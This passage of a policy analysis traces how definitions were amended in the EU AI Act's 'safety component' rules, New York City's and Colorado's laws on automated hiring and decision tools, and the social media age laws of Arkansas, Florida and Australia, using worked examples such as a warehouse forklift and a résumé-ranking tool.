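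The Council presidency proposed different wording in an internal note of 17 April, the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The proposal kept the old definition and added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The stated aim was "to clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as high-risk". The enacted definition uses the presidency's wording. The recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts more stress on clarity, but also says the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

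A warehouse forklift with three AI features illustrates the effect. The first brakes when a person steps in front of the forklift. It is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The second is a voice assistant that tells the driver which shelf to visit. The amended Act excludes it because it is used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance or convenience, though its maker might previously have worried that any AI in a dangerous machine counted. The third steers the forklift along the fastest route. Its purpose is efficiency, but the forklift could run someone over if the feature failed. It therefore remains a safety component, because the amended Article 6 expressly includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

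The change was therefore smaller than the note's stated aim suggests. It also excluded products that need an outside check only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The German machinery makers' association VDMA supported the Council's wording but wanted to add a condition from the EU's Machinery Regulation, under which a safety component is one that the product does not need to function, or that an ordinary part could replace. The condition would have aligned the definitions in the two laws, but if the forklift could not drive without the software that also controls its emergency brake, the maker could have argued that the software was not a safety component. Legislators did not add the condition.

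Industry gained more from a change to the list of products. Parliament wanted to move every product law in Section A of the Act's first annex, including those on medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery, to Section B. Products in Section B follow their own safety laws, and few of the AI Act's provisions apply to them directly. The Council of the European Union recorded no support among governments for moving all of them, but listed moving some, such as machinery, as a possible concession. Bracy reported in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Machinery was the only one of these sectors to move.

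The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) took some of the credit for the transfer, describing it as one of the main proposals in a letter it had organised and more than 50 associations had signed. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the association estimated that avoiding double checks would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, and complained that the deal had left medical devices behind. The new definition did little for makers of those devices either, because software that diagnoses disease is often a medical device in its own right and can therefore be high-risk without being a safety component.

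Makers of devices that stayed in Section A may still get some relief. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and can then limit the Act's requirements for those products. The April draft would have let it do this through implementing acts. VDMA objected that governments could do little to stop such acts, and suggested delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can veto. The enacted text uses delegated acts.

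Unions opposed the outcome. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, blamed the Commission, some governments and some groups in Parliament. It saw the outcome as a continuation of the 2023 talks on the Machinery Regulation, in which the number of machine categories that needed an outside check fell from 25 to six. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* warned of two years of uncertainty while the Commission writes AI requirements into the machinery law.

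The warning is fair, but the gap also exists for other high-risk products. The same amendments postponed the AI Act's own rules for high-risk products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, the date by which the new machinery requirements must apply. Workers will have less protection than under the other product laws only if the Commission misses that deadline or writes weaker requirements.

Industry publicly asked for the transfer of machinery, and Parliament accepted a smaller version of what it had proposed, so the transfer is an interest-group change reached through a bargain between the institutions. The definition of "safety component" changed both because the old wording left makers unsure what a safety function was and because Parliament and the Council wanted fewer systems to count as high-risk. Parliament and the Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it took effect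 on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The definition still matters for forklifts, because the Commission must write the new machinery requirements for AI systems that serve as safety components.

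## Automated decisions: New York City and Colorado, 2020 to 2026

The EU's definition of "AI system" depends on how a program works. A law on automated decisions must also specify how much a program has to contribute to a decision about a person before the law applies. Few employers let software hire people by itself. Usually a program scores the applicants and a person chooses among them, who may follow the scores closely or ignore them. If a law covers only decisions that software makes alone, an employer can avoid it by having someone click "approve". A law that covers any software used in hiring would apply even to the word processor used for rejection letters.

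New York City's law on hiring tools covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Colorado's 2024 law on AI used the phrase "substantial factor", and the law that replaced it in 2026 uses "materially influence".

### Two tools in one hiring round

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a sales job. A ranking tool compares each résumé with those of the company's best salespeople and scores it from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads the 40 highest-scoring résumés and invites six people to an interview. A scheduling tool then emails the six, offers them free times from the recruiter's calendar and books the interviews.

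The recruiter chose all six, but nobody read the other 360 applications, so the score alone decided 90 percent of the cases. The scheduling tool normally has no effect on who gets the job, but it would if the company set it to drop anyone who failed to reply within a day.

### New York City's bill, 2020 and 2021

Councilwoman Laurie Cumbo's bill, Int. 1894, reached the City Council on 27 February 2020 (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring*, 2020). It mainly regulated vendors of hiring tools, who would have had to audit the tools for bias before selling them and offer further audits afterwards (Maurer, *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*, 2020). Employers would have had to tell applicants about the tools.

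The introduced text covered systems that rest on statistical theory, such as linear regression and neural networks, and that automatically filter candidates to establish preferred ones. It did not specify how much weight the employer had to give the result. The ranking tool probably met this definition. A tool that only displayed scores and let the recruiter pick a cut-off might not have, because it did not filter candidates itself.

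Civil rights groups criticized the bill at a hearing in November 2020. Cahn (2020), who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, urged the Council to "dramatically expand" the definition. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) opposed the bill because it would "give cover to vendors" of discriminatory systems. In a letter published by BetaNYC (2020), a coalition of civil rights and labour groups warned that the wording "could prove counterproductive".

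The definition in the New York City Council's amended text, *Int. No. 1894-A*, covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The amendment broadened the definition by dropping the requirement that a tool filter people, but narrowed it by requiring the output to play a substantial part in the decision.

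The Council also moved the main duty from sellers to employers, who may not use a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. This may explain why a contribution test appeared, since an employer can know how much weight it gives a score, while a vendor cannot know this before a sale. The shift does not explain the word "substantially", which the advocates had no reason to want. The word could have come from employers, a compromise or a cautious drafter, and the text does not show which.

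The New York City Council passed the bill on 10 November 2021, and it became law after the mayor returned it unsigned, according to the certificate on the Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021).

### The city's rules on "substantially assist or replace"

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adopted rules in April 2023 and began enforcement that July. Under the rules, an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement only if at least one of these is true:

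- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The output weighs more than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including a person's judgement.

The department's first proposal, in September 2022, also covered using the output to "modify" such a conclusion. It would have applied to a recruiter who moved a candidate from second place to fifth after seeing a low score. The final rules dropped "modify."

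The law covers the example company because it rejected 360 people on the score alone. The company could instead give each applicant one point for a score above 70, one for a relevant degree and one for two years' experience, and interview everyone with at least two points. The law would not cover the company then, because the score would weigh the same as the other criteria. Yet an applicant with a degree and no experience would get an interview only if the software scored her above 70.

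Employers could not tell what "substantially" meant, and the rules fixed that by setting a high threshold. A lower threshold, such as any output that can change who gets an interview, would have been clear too. Employers also choose the weights and are usually the only ones who know them.

### What employers did

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. Of these employers, 18 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted a notice to applicants. The researchers did not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the definition, and one that decides it doesn't does not have to post anything. They called this result "null compliance".

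Employers' control over the definition may also have affected which audits appeared. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results concluded that the law did not apply to them.

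A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that the definition is only part of the explanation. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had received two complaints in two years, and the city's hotline misrouted most of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Both sets of reviewers used the same definition, so much of the gap came from how thoroughly they looked.

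Some of the 391 employers presumably use no such tool either. Neither study can show how many posted nothing for that reason, how many relied on the "weighs more" rule and how many ignored the law. If the city had required employers that use scoring software to file a short statement of why they are exempt, researchers could have separated the three groups.

### Colorado's bill, April and May 2024

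Colorado's law covered more than hiring. Senator Robert Rodriguez modelled SB 24-205 on a Connecticut proposal and introduced it on 10 April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance.

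As filed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classed a system as high-risk only if someone had "specifically developed and marketed" or substantially modified it to make consequential decisions or be a substantial factor in them. It defined a substantial factor as a "key factor" in a person's decision. The bill also excluded systems for four kinds of task, including a "narrow procedural task" and a "preparatory task" before an assessment.

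These four exclusions match Article 6 of the EU AI Act almost word for word. The EU exclusions do not apply to any system that profiles people, but the Colorado bill left that condition out. The maker of the ranking tool could therefore have argued that scoring résumés only prepares for the recruiter's assessment. That argument would fail in the EU because scoring applicants is profiling.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), a full replacement text for the Senate Judiciary Committee, removed the exclusion for preparatory tasks. It replaced "developed and marketed" with "when deployed", so a general chatbot would become high-risk if a recruiter used it to rank résumés. It also replaced "key factor" with a factor that assists in making the decision and "is capable of altering the outcome".

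Rodriguez then wrote another replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024). It added that a substantial factor includes any AI output about a consumer that someone uses "as a basis" for the decision, and that wording became law. It also dropped the duties for general-purpose models and removed criminal justice and essential utilities from the list of consequential decisions. The final law therefore covered fewer kinds of decision than the committee text, but more kinds of AI contribution to a decision than the introduced bill. This looks like a trade, though the amendments include no explanation.

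As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) also lists eighteen technologies that are not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, video games and certain chatbots, but only if they neither make a consequential decision nor are a substantial factor in one. Technologies that meet this condition were already outside the definition, so the list did not narrow it. The list resembles the words that congressional staffers told Gluck and Bressman they add purely to satisfy stakeholders.

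The exclusion for a "narrow procedural task" had no such condition, and the bill did not define the term. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, supported the bill but warned in May 2024 that companies might describe résumé screening as a procedural task.

### The failed rewrite and the delay of 2025

Polis signed the law but objected that it created a "complex compliance regime," and he soon set up a working group to revise it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies.

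In December 2024, BSA, a trade association of business software companies, submitted a mark-up of the law that defined a high-risk system as one whose intended purpose is to make a consequential decision (BSA, 2024). This definition would have restored much of the "developed and marketed" test from the introduced bill and protected a company whose general-purpose software a customer used for hiring.

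Rodriguez's spring 2025 bill in the Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, kept "substantial factor" in the definition but applied some duties only to systems that were the "principal basis" for a decision. It added tools for "managing meeting schedules" to the exclusions and limited every exclusion, including the one for procedural tasks, to tools that were not a substantial factor.

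The bill would have made larger changes outside the definition of a high-risk system. It would have ended the duty of reasonable care and exempted small, young companies from some disclosures. It would also have exempted employers from some requirements if they used AI only to recruit outside candidates and gave those candidates certain information about it. The company with 400 applicants would have gained more from that hiring exemption than from the bill's changes to "substantial factor".

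The bill did not satisfy enough of the parties, so Rodriguez had a committee drop it in May 2025. Legislators tried again in a special session that August but agreed only to delay the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

### The replacement of May 2026

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill replaced the 2024 law before that law took effect.

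Colorado's enacted text, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system". It covers "automated decision-making technology", defined as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The technology does not have to infer anything or learn from data. Colorado's definition therefore covers a loan formula whose numbers a bank officer chose by hand, which is probably not an AI system under the EU's definition.

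The law's duties apply when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how someone makes the decision. Clerical and incidental uses do not count.

| Text | What the tool must do | Résumé ranker | Scheduling tool |
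|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bill, 2020 | Filter candidates to establish preferred ones | Probably covered | Not covered |
| New York City law with 2023 rules | Be the only factor, outweigh each other factor, or overrule another conclusion | Covered, but not if the score has equal weight with other criteria | Not covered |
| Colorado bill, April 2024 | Be a "key factor" | Disputed, as a preparatory task | Not covered |
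| Colorado law, May 2024 | Assist the decision and be capable of altering it | Covered, unless ranking is a "narrow procedural task" | Not covered |
| Colorado bill, 2025 | The same, but be the "principal basis" for some duties | Covered, with lighter duties in hiring | Not covered unless it is a substantial factor |
| Colorado law, 2026 | Be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome | Covered | Not covered unless it affects who is hired |

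The ranking tool shows how little the contribution test narrowed. The 2024 law covered the tool because its score could alter the outcome, and the 2026 law covers it because ranking is listed as a way to affect an outcome. The two laws may differ if the recruiter reads all 400 résumés with the scores visible and chooses the same six people she would have chosen without them, because the scores could have altered the outcome but did not affect it. In practice, neither she nor a rejected applicant could easily prove that the scores had no effect.

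The new text is stricter on the scheduling tool in one respect, because it excludes "routine scheduling" only if the scheduling does not materially influence matters such as selection or pay. It therefore covers a tool that drops people who reply slowly, whereas under the 2024 law the tool's maker could have argued that it was intended for a narrow procedural task. The same condition could bring in software that assigns shifts, if it cuts some workers' hours and so their pay. The new exclusion for procedural tasks is also conditional, which closes most of the gap Consumer Reports had pointed out.

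Other wording narrowed the law much more. Employment now counts only if it creates or may create an "employer-employee relationship", so a delivery app could argue that the law doesn't cover software that chooses its independent contractors. The list of decisions no longer includes legal services. The law now excludes calculators, databases and similar technologies without the circular condition. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes new accommodations for health-care organisations, insurers, lenders, schools and regulated medical devices, which it calls "absent or underdeveloped" in the 2024 law. The law also expanded to protect people from outside Colorado whom a business evaluates for an opportunity in the state.

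### What each side gave up

Companies had argued that the 2024 law was too complex and costly, and the governor agreed from the start. The companies succeeded in removing the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

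Consumer groups wanted people to know when software was used to judge them and to be able to challenge the result, and the law kept much of this. A company must tell people that it uses such software and, if the decision goes against them, explain the software's role within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination.

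The clearest compromise concerns general-purpose software. The introduced bill and BSA's mark-up looked to what the developer had intended, and the 2024 law looked to how the customer used the system. The 2026 law splits the test. An employer that asks a general chatbot to pick the best 40 résumés has to notify the applicants, because its own use triggers its duties. The chatbot's developer has to supply documentation only if someone marketed, configured or contracted the product for such decisions. Each party therefore answers for what it controls. (Colorado regulates companion chatbots and similar products in a separate law.)

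The sponsors and votes suggest that the replacement was a bargained change. All the named sponsors of the 2024 act were Democrats, while the 2026 act also lists seven Republican senators. The bargaining happened mostly before the bill appeared. The version that the Senate amended on 6 May, also published as the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines "materially influence" exactly as the signed act does, so the House did not change that definition. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the revision partly to "extensive pushback by industry" and to a lawsuit, so the bargain was also a response to pressure from interest groups.

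The new law's scope is "significantly narrower", as the firm says, for the exempt sectors and everyday software. For a tool that ranks applicants, most of the relief comes from lighter duties rather than the narrower scope.

The meaning of "materially influence" may still change, because Colorado's attorney general may issue rules with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators" for the phrase. New York's rules show how much an agency can narrow a statutory phrase. Colorado's attorney general can narrow this one less, because the statute already covers any factor that is more than trivial and affects the outcome. A rule that covered only the criterion with the greatest weight would contradict the statute.

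### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in federal court to stop Colorado from enforcing the 2024 law. The attorney general agreed to hold off, and the two sides filed a joint motion. The judge then barred the attorney general from investigating or punishing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same session, so it applies to SB 26-189.

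Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May 2026 that xAI had signalled it would file a new motion against the replacement law, and had until 11 June to do so. In July, National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) still advised companies to prepare for the law to take effect on 1 January 2027. If the injunction request is still pending on that date, the notice and review duties will apply, but the attorney general will be unable to enforce them.

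## Social media platforms: Arkansas, Florida and Australia, 2023 to 2026

Whether a website is social enough to count as social media is a question of degree, like how much software influences a decision. Facebook lets people create a profile, post, see other people's posts and send messages. Many services that legislators rarely have in mind offer the same features. Roblox players publish games and chat with each other, LinkedIn users post about their jobs, and YouTube viewers subscribe to channels and comment on videos. Snapchat began as a way to send pictures to friends and later added public posts.

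A definition of social media that lists features covers nearly every service with accounts and comments. Arkansas legislators narrowed their definition with a test of the service's purpose and a long list of exclusions. Florida legislators used numerical criteria, such as how much time young users spend on a service. Australia's parliament passed a broad definition and let a minister write the exclusions later.

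### Arkansas Senate Bill 396, exclusion by exclusion

Senator Tyler Dees filed Arkansas *Senate Bill 396* on 9 March 2023. It required social media companies to have an outside firm check the age of new account holders, and to get a parent's consent for anyone under 18. These requirements applied to a "social media company" that let people onto its "social media platform", so a service that fell outside either definition was exempt.

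| Stage | "Social media company" | "Social media platform" |
|---|---|---|
| As filed, 9 March | A forum where people create a profile, post, view posts and interact. Excludes businesses with revenue under $100 million | A service with a "substantial function" of connecting users socially. Excludes twelve functions, including email, private messaging, licensed streaming, shopping and cloud storage, and businesses under $100 million |
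| Senate amendment, 27 March | Profile or account must be "for the purpose of interacting socially". Excludes some subscription media and gaming companies. Drops the revenue exclusion | Almost unchanged |
| House amendment, 4 April | Purpose must be the "primary" one. Excludes career networks and some companies that offer cloud storage or school technology | Unchanged |

Some of the changes came from confusion. The bill filed in Arkansas placed classified advertising sites and school software under the heading "academic or scholarly research", where they did not belong. The General Assembly tried to fix this in the Senate amendment by giving them a separate heading, "Other research". The new heading still classed them as research, which no company had an obvious reason to want.

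A clause about short videos went wrong in a similar way. The Senate amendment excluded media companies whose users "follow or subscribe unilaterally", which might describe TikTok. The drafters then added that a company whose users make short clips of dancing "does not meet the exclusion", but they listed this sentence as a separate exclusion. CNN's *Arkansas governor signs sweeping bill imposing a minimum age limit* (2023) reported that the sentence exempted the platforms the sponsors had named as targets. The later printed code attaches the sentence to the exclusion it limits, which removes the problem.

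The House amendment in the Arkansas General Assembly's final text did more to help particular companies because it excluded any company that provides "career development opportunities". Dees told the Senate that this was meant for LinkedIn, which he called a business networking site. The exclusion benefited Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, but it also made the wording fit the law's aim better, since the sponsors were worried about children and not job seekers.

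It is harder to defend the exclusion for a company that offers cloud storage, cybersecurity or school technology and earns less than 25 percent of its revenue from a social media platform. Google offers cloud storage, and YouTube's advertising brought in about a tenth of the revenue of Google's parent company in 2022. YouTube is exempt if the "company" is Google, but not if it is YouTube alone, because almost all of YouTube's revenue comes from the platform. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders said when she signed the bill on 12 April that Google and Amazon were exempt, while Dees declined to tell CNN whether the law covered YouTube.

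The filed bill already excluded cloud storage and software used by schools, so the new cloud storage exclusion added protection only for a company's other services, such as a video platform. This weakens the innocent explanation that Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, offered in MediaPost's *Arkansas Passes Bill Banning Minors From Social Media Without Parents' Consent*, that legislators might have wanted to protect educational services. Dees also said on the Senate floor that he had made some of the exemptions and adjustments in consultation with Apple, Meta and Google. These facts make the cloud storage clause an interest-group change, although nobody has published a draft showing which company wrote it.

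Another change limited the law to people who create an account, whereas the filed bill had covered anyone who "has or creates" one. Dees said he wanted to focus on new accounts made by children. Platforms could therefore keep their existing teenage users.

### Whose primary purpose?

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Snapchat's owner Snap, Pinterest and Nextdoor, sued to stop the law, now called Act 689. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked it on 31 August 2023, the day before it was due to take effect. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) describes how he asked Tony Allen, a British specialist in age checks whom the state had called as its expert witness, whether the law covered Snapchat. Allen thought it did, because of Snapchat's "primary purpose". The judge then asked the state's lawyer, who answered that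 Snapchat's primary purpose put it outside the law.

Snapchat's product director guessed that his company was exempt until he read a news report in which a sponsor of the bill named Snapchat as a target. If the company guessed wrong, it faced penalties of $2,500 per violation and possibly criminal charges.

Judge Brooks's *Judgment* (2025) and accompanying opinion, both issued on 31 March, permanently struck down the law. He found that legislators had not defined "primary purpose" or said whose purpose counted. A company might run a forum to sell advertising while its users join to talk to friends, or a user might join Nextdoor to find a plumber and end up chatting with the neighbours. Judges can often apply a vague standard to known facts, but the Act did not make clear which facts mattered. "Substantial function" and "predominant function" were similarly unclear. Snapchat offers both private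 messages and public stories, and the Act gave no way to decide which predominates.

The state replied that anyone of ordinary intelligence could tell that the law covered Meta, Twitter and TikTok. Brooks was more concerned about the services whose coverage was unclear. The state's reasons for exempting Snapchat, such as its lack of public commenting, matched none of the Act's exclusions, and the state did not mention Pinterest.

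The word "primary" entered the bill only eight days before the governor signed it. The addition narrowed the definition, and the phrase containing it became central to the vagueness ruling. Without the word, the judge might still have asked whose purpose counted, but a platform could not have avoided coverage by arguing that social interaction was only a secondary purpose.

The exclusions also weakened the law in court. American courts are much stricter with laws that single out speakers or content than with neutral rules, and in 2023 Brooks wrote that the exclusions seemed to show that the state had "selected a few platforms for regulation while ignoring all the rest". Dees had consulted Meta about the exclusions, and an association Meta belonged to later used them as evidence against the law. This doesn't prove that Meta planned it, but a sponsor who accepts exclusions from companies should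 expect to justify them to a judge.

### The 2025 rewrite

Sanders had asked for new legislation in her 2025 State of the State address, according to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Announces New Social Media Protections*. After the March ruling, legislators also needed a new definition. They passed one within two weeks, and Sanders signed it as the Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 900 of the Regular Session* (2025) on 21 April.

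The act deletes "social media company", "primary purpose" and the $100 million threshold. A platform is now a business that meets six conditions, all of them about what it does:

- It is designed for users to interact with each other, with groups or with the public.
- It ties a username, image or other identifier to each account.
- It lets users create a profile with personal or professional information.
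- It lets users follow or connect with each other, for example through likes.
- It earns its revenue primarily from user engagement, including advertising.
- People in Arkansas use it.

The bill replaces the old list of exclusions with a short one that includes email providers, schools and not-for-profit organisations. The Arkansas House of Representatives (2025) said the bill "clarifies" the definition to "expand protections to additional platforms". As the table shows, "expand" is more accurate than "clarifies".

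| Text | Snapchat | YouTube | LinkedIn | Truth Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As filed, March 2023 | Disputed | Probably covered | Probably covered | Excluded by revenue |
| Act 689, April 2023 | Disputed | Excluded, in the court's reading | Excluded | Excluded by revenue |
| Act 900, April 2025 | Covered | Covered | Uncertain | Probably covered |

LinkedIn is uncertain because the new profile condition mentions "professional details", but the company earns much of its money by selling tools to recruiters.

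The rewrite removed most of the vagueness. Act 901, a companion law on harmful platform designs, uses much the same definition. According to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas, 2025), neither side disputed which platforms Act 901 covered when NetChoice challenged it. The covered platforms included Snapchat, Pinterest and Nextdoor, the three services whose status had been in doubt.

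But Act 900 introduced new mistakes. It added a second term, "covered social media platform", which includes any messaging service or "other online platform" that minors are likely to use. Read literally, that covers an online dictionary. The penalties for letting a minor onto a platform apply to this broader category, while the old duty to check ages still applies to a "social media company", a term the act no longer defines.

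The worst problem came from the definition of "user", which legislators left unchanged. Since the first draft in 2023, it had meant someone who can view posts but is *not* an account holder. This did little harm while the main duties applied to account holders. Act 900 then required platforms to give parents an online dashboard for each "minor user" and added other protections for users, including limits on notifications, recommendations and bots that appear human. The dashboard would therefore have shown parents the habits of children without accounts, whom the platform could not easily identify, and left out children with accounts.

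Brooks blocked Act 900 on 20 April 2026. *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (Goldman, 2026) says the dashboard problem was probably "the result of a botched amendment". The drafting history suggests a slightly different mistake, in which the drafters reused an old word without checking its definition. Legislators had replaced a definition of "social media platform" that nobody could apply with one that was easier to apply but too broad. The judge also objected to its breadth, because it included sites such as Nextdoor and Pinterest, where he thought sexual exploitation of children unlikely.

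Goldman, a law professor who opposes mandatory age checks, would like courts to hold that every definition of social media will cover both too much and too little. Schuett scored definitions of AI and reached a similar result for completeness, but he did not conclude that legislators should give up. The harm from an imprecise definition also depends on the duty it triggers. Mistakenly requiring Pinterest to provide a privacy notice does much less harm than mistakenly requiring it to check the identification of every adult who wants to look at recipes.

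Arkansas has appealed against the rulings on all three acts. The state defended Acts 900 and 901 in its August 2026 *Defendants-Appellants' Opening Brief* (Griffin, Patterson and colleagues, 2026). NetChoice was still contesting the laws that October, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026).

### Florida's vetoed bill and its replacement

Florida legislators passed HB 1 in February 2024. The bill banned anyone under 16 from having a social media account, even with a parent's permission. Its definition covered platforms that tracked account holders, let them interact, used their data to select content, and had features that were addictive, harmful or deceptive, or that were designed to create a compulsive need to use the service. As in Arkansas, it also had a long list of exclusions by function. A platform could have disputed whether its features were addictive, harmful or deceptive,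 and what its engineers had designed them to do.

Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed HB 1 on 1 March, mentioning parents' rights and adults' ability to speak anonymously. He signed HB 3 on 25 March. It bans accounts for children under 14 and lets 14- and 15-year-olds have one if a parent agrees. A service is now a social media platform only if it passes four tests:

- Users can upload content or view other users' content or activity.
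- At least 10 percent of its daily active users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more on it on the days they use it.
- It uses algorithms that select content based on data about users.
- It has at least one listed feature: infinite scrolling, push notifications, visible counts of likes and similar reactions, autoplaying video or live-streaming.

The definition excludes by function only services used exclusively for email or private messaging. "Daily active users" are people who used the service on at least 80 percent of days in the past year, or 292 days out of 365. An app with 50,000 such users under 16 meets the time test if 5,000 of them average two hours a day, even if the other 45,000 spend ten minutes. A teenager who uses the app only on weekends doesn't count, even at eight hours a day.

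The time test solves the problem that defeated Arkansas's first law because it depends on a fact rather than a purpose. But it is also circular, since a company must know which users are under 16 to calculate whether it has to check ages. Only the company has the data on how long those users stay. A platform can lawfully avoid coverage by getting children to spend less time on it, which may be what legislators wanted.

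The new age limits were a bargain between the governor and the legislature after the veto, but the veto does not explain the new definition, which was probably written with a lawsuit in mind. Paul Renner, the House speaker, stressed that HB 3 addressed addictive features and not the content of speech, a distinction that determines how strictly a court examines a law. Dropping most of the exclusions helped that argument. Replacing "addictive" with named features was also a technical correction, because companies then knew what to look for, although the numbers were a policy choice.

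The trade associations NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sued over Florida's HB 3. In March 2025 Judge Mark Walker refused to block the law because they had not shown that any of their members met its definition, including the time test. After they submitted more evidence, he blocked the law's main provisions in June. In November 2025 a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit suspended his order, which allowed Florida to enforce the law during the appeal. The majority thought the law was probably content-neutral.

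The same appeals court made such challenges harder in October 2026, when it rejected NetChoice's case against a Georgia law that requires parental consent for users under 16. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which the court faulted NetChoice for listing only some of its covered members and for not addressing the "full range" of the law's applications. Challengers who want a whole law struck down in Florida, Georgia or Alabama must now show in some detail what its definition covers. In Arkansas, which is in a different circuit, Brooks had counted uncertainty about coverage against the state, as a reason to strike down its law.

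### Australia's exemptions by rule

Australia's parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it. The Act requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parents cannot consent on a child's behalf.

Australia's definition covers a service if enabling social interaction between users is its sole purpose or "a significant purpose", and if users can link to or interact with each other and post material. An older Australian law had used "sole or primary purpose". The broader wording avoids some of the Arkansas argument, because a service with several important purposes is covered as long as social interaction is one of them. It also covers messaging apps and many games, so the Act lets the communications minister exclude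 services through rules, after seeking and considering advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator.

This arrangement let legislators vote before anyone had settled the exclusions. Michelle Rowland, then the communications minister, announced that the government would exempt messaging, games, and services important for health and education, including YouTube. Correspondence made public in 2025 showed that she had also assured YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, of the exemption.

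Meta, Snap and TikTok objected that YouTube offered much the same features as they did, including short videos chosen by an algorithm. TikTok compared the plan to exempt YouTube with banning soft drinks for children but exempting Coca-Cola. The competitors had an interest in the outcome, but they were right about the features. YouTube also had a reasonable case, since many teachers use its videos in class.

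Anika Wells replaced Rowland in May 2025. In June the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, advised her not to exempt YouTube by name. Inman Grant cited a survey in which nearly four in ten children who had encountered harmful content said their most recent or most serious experience was on YouTube. YouTube's popularity could partly explain that figure, because a service that most children use will produce more bad experiences even if it is no more dangerous than others. She also argued that platforms change their features, so an exclusion for a named company can outlast the reason for it.

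Google lobbied to keep the exemption, arguing that YouTube was a video library rather than social media, and raised the possibility of a legal challenge. Wells dropped the exemption at the end of July 2025, which she could do without a vote in parliament because it had been promised but never made law. The final rules exempted services by their main purpose, such as messaging, gaming, education or health, and did not name YouTube. Children can still watch YouTube without an account, but Google objected that they then lose the parental controls that accounts provide.

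The original promise to exempt YouTube looks like an interest-group change, though there was a reasonable educational argument for it. Its withdrawal followed the regulator's advice, but also gave YouTube's competitors what they had asked for. Using a broad definition and leaving the details to later rules was partly a way to act fast. This approach moved the lobbying from parliament to one minister's office, and the public learned about the correspondence only later. It also made mistakes easier to reverse than in Arkansas, which needed a new act to remove its exclusion for Google.

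The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. At that time, the regulator's list covered ten platforms, including YouTube, Snapchat and Reddit, but not Pinterest, Discord or Roblox. Reddit challenged the law in Australia's High Court that month.

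## Frontier AI models: California and New York, 2024 to 2026

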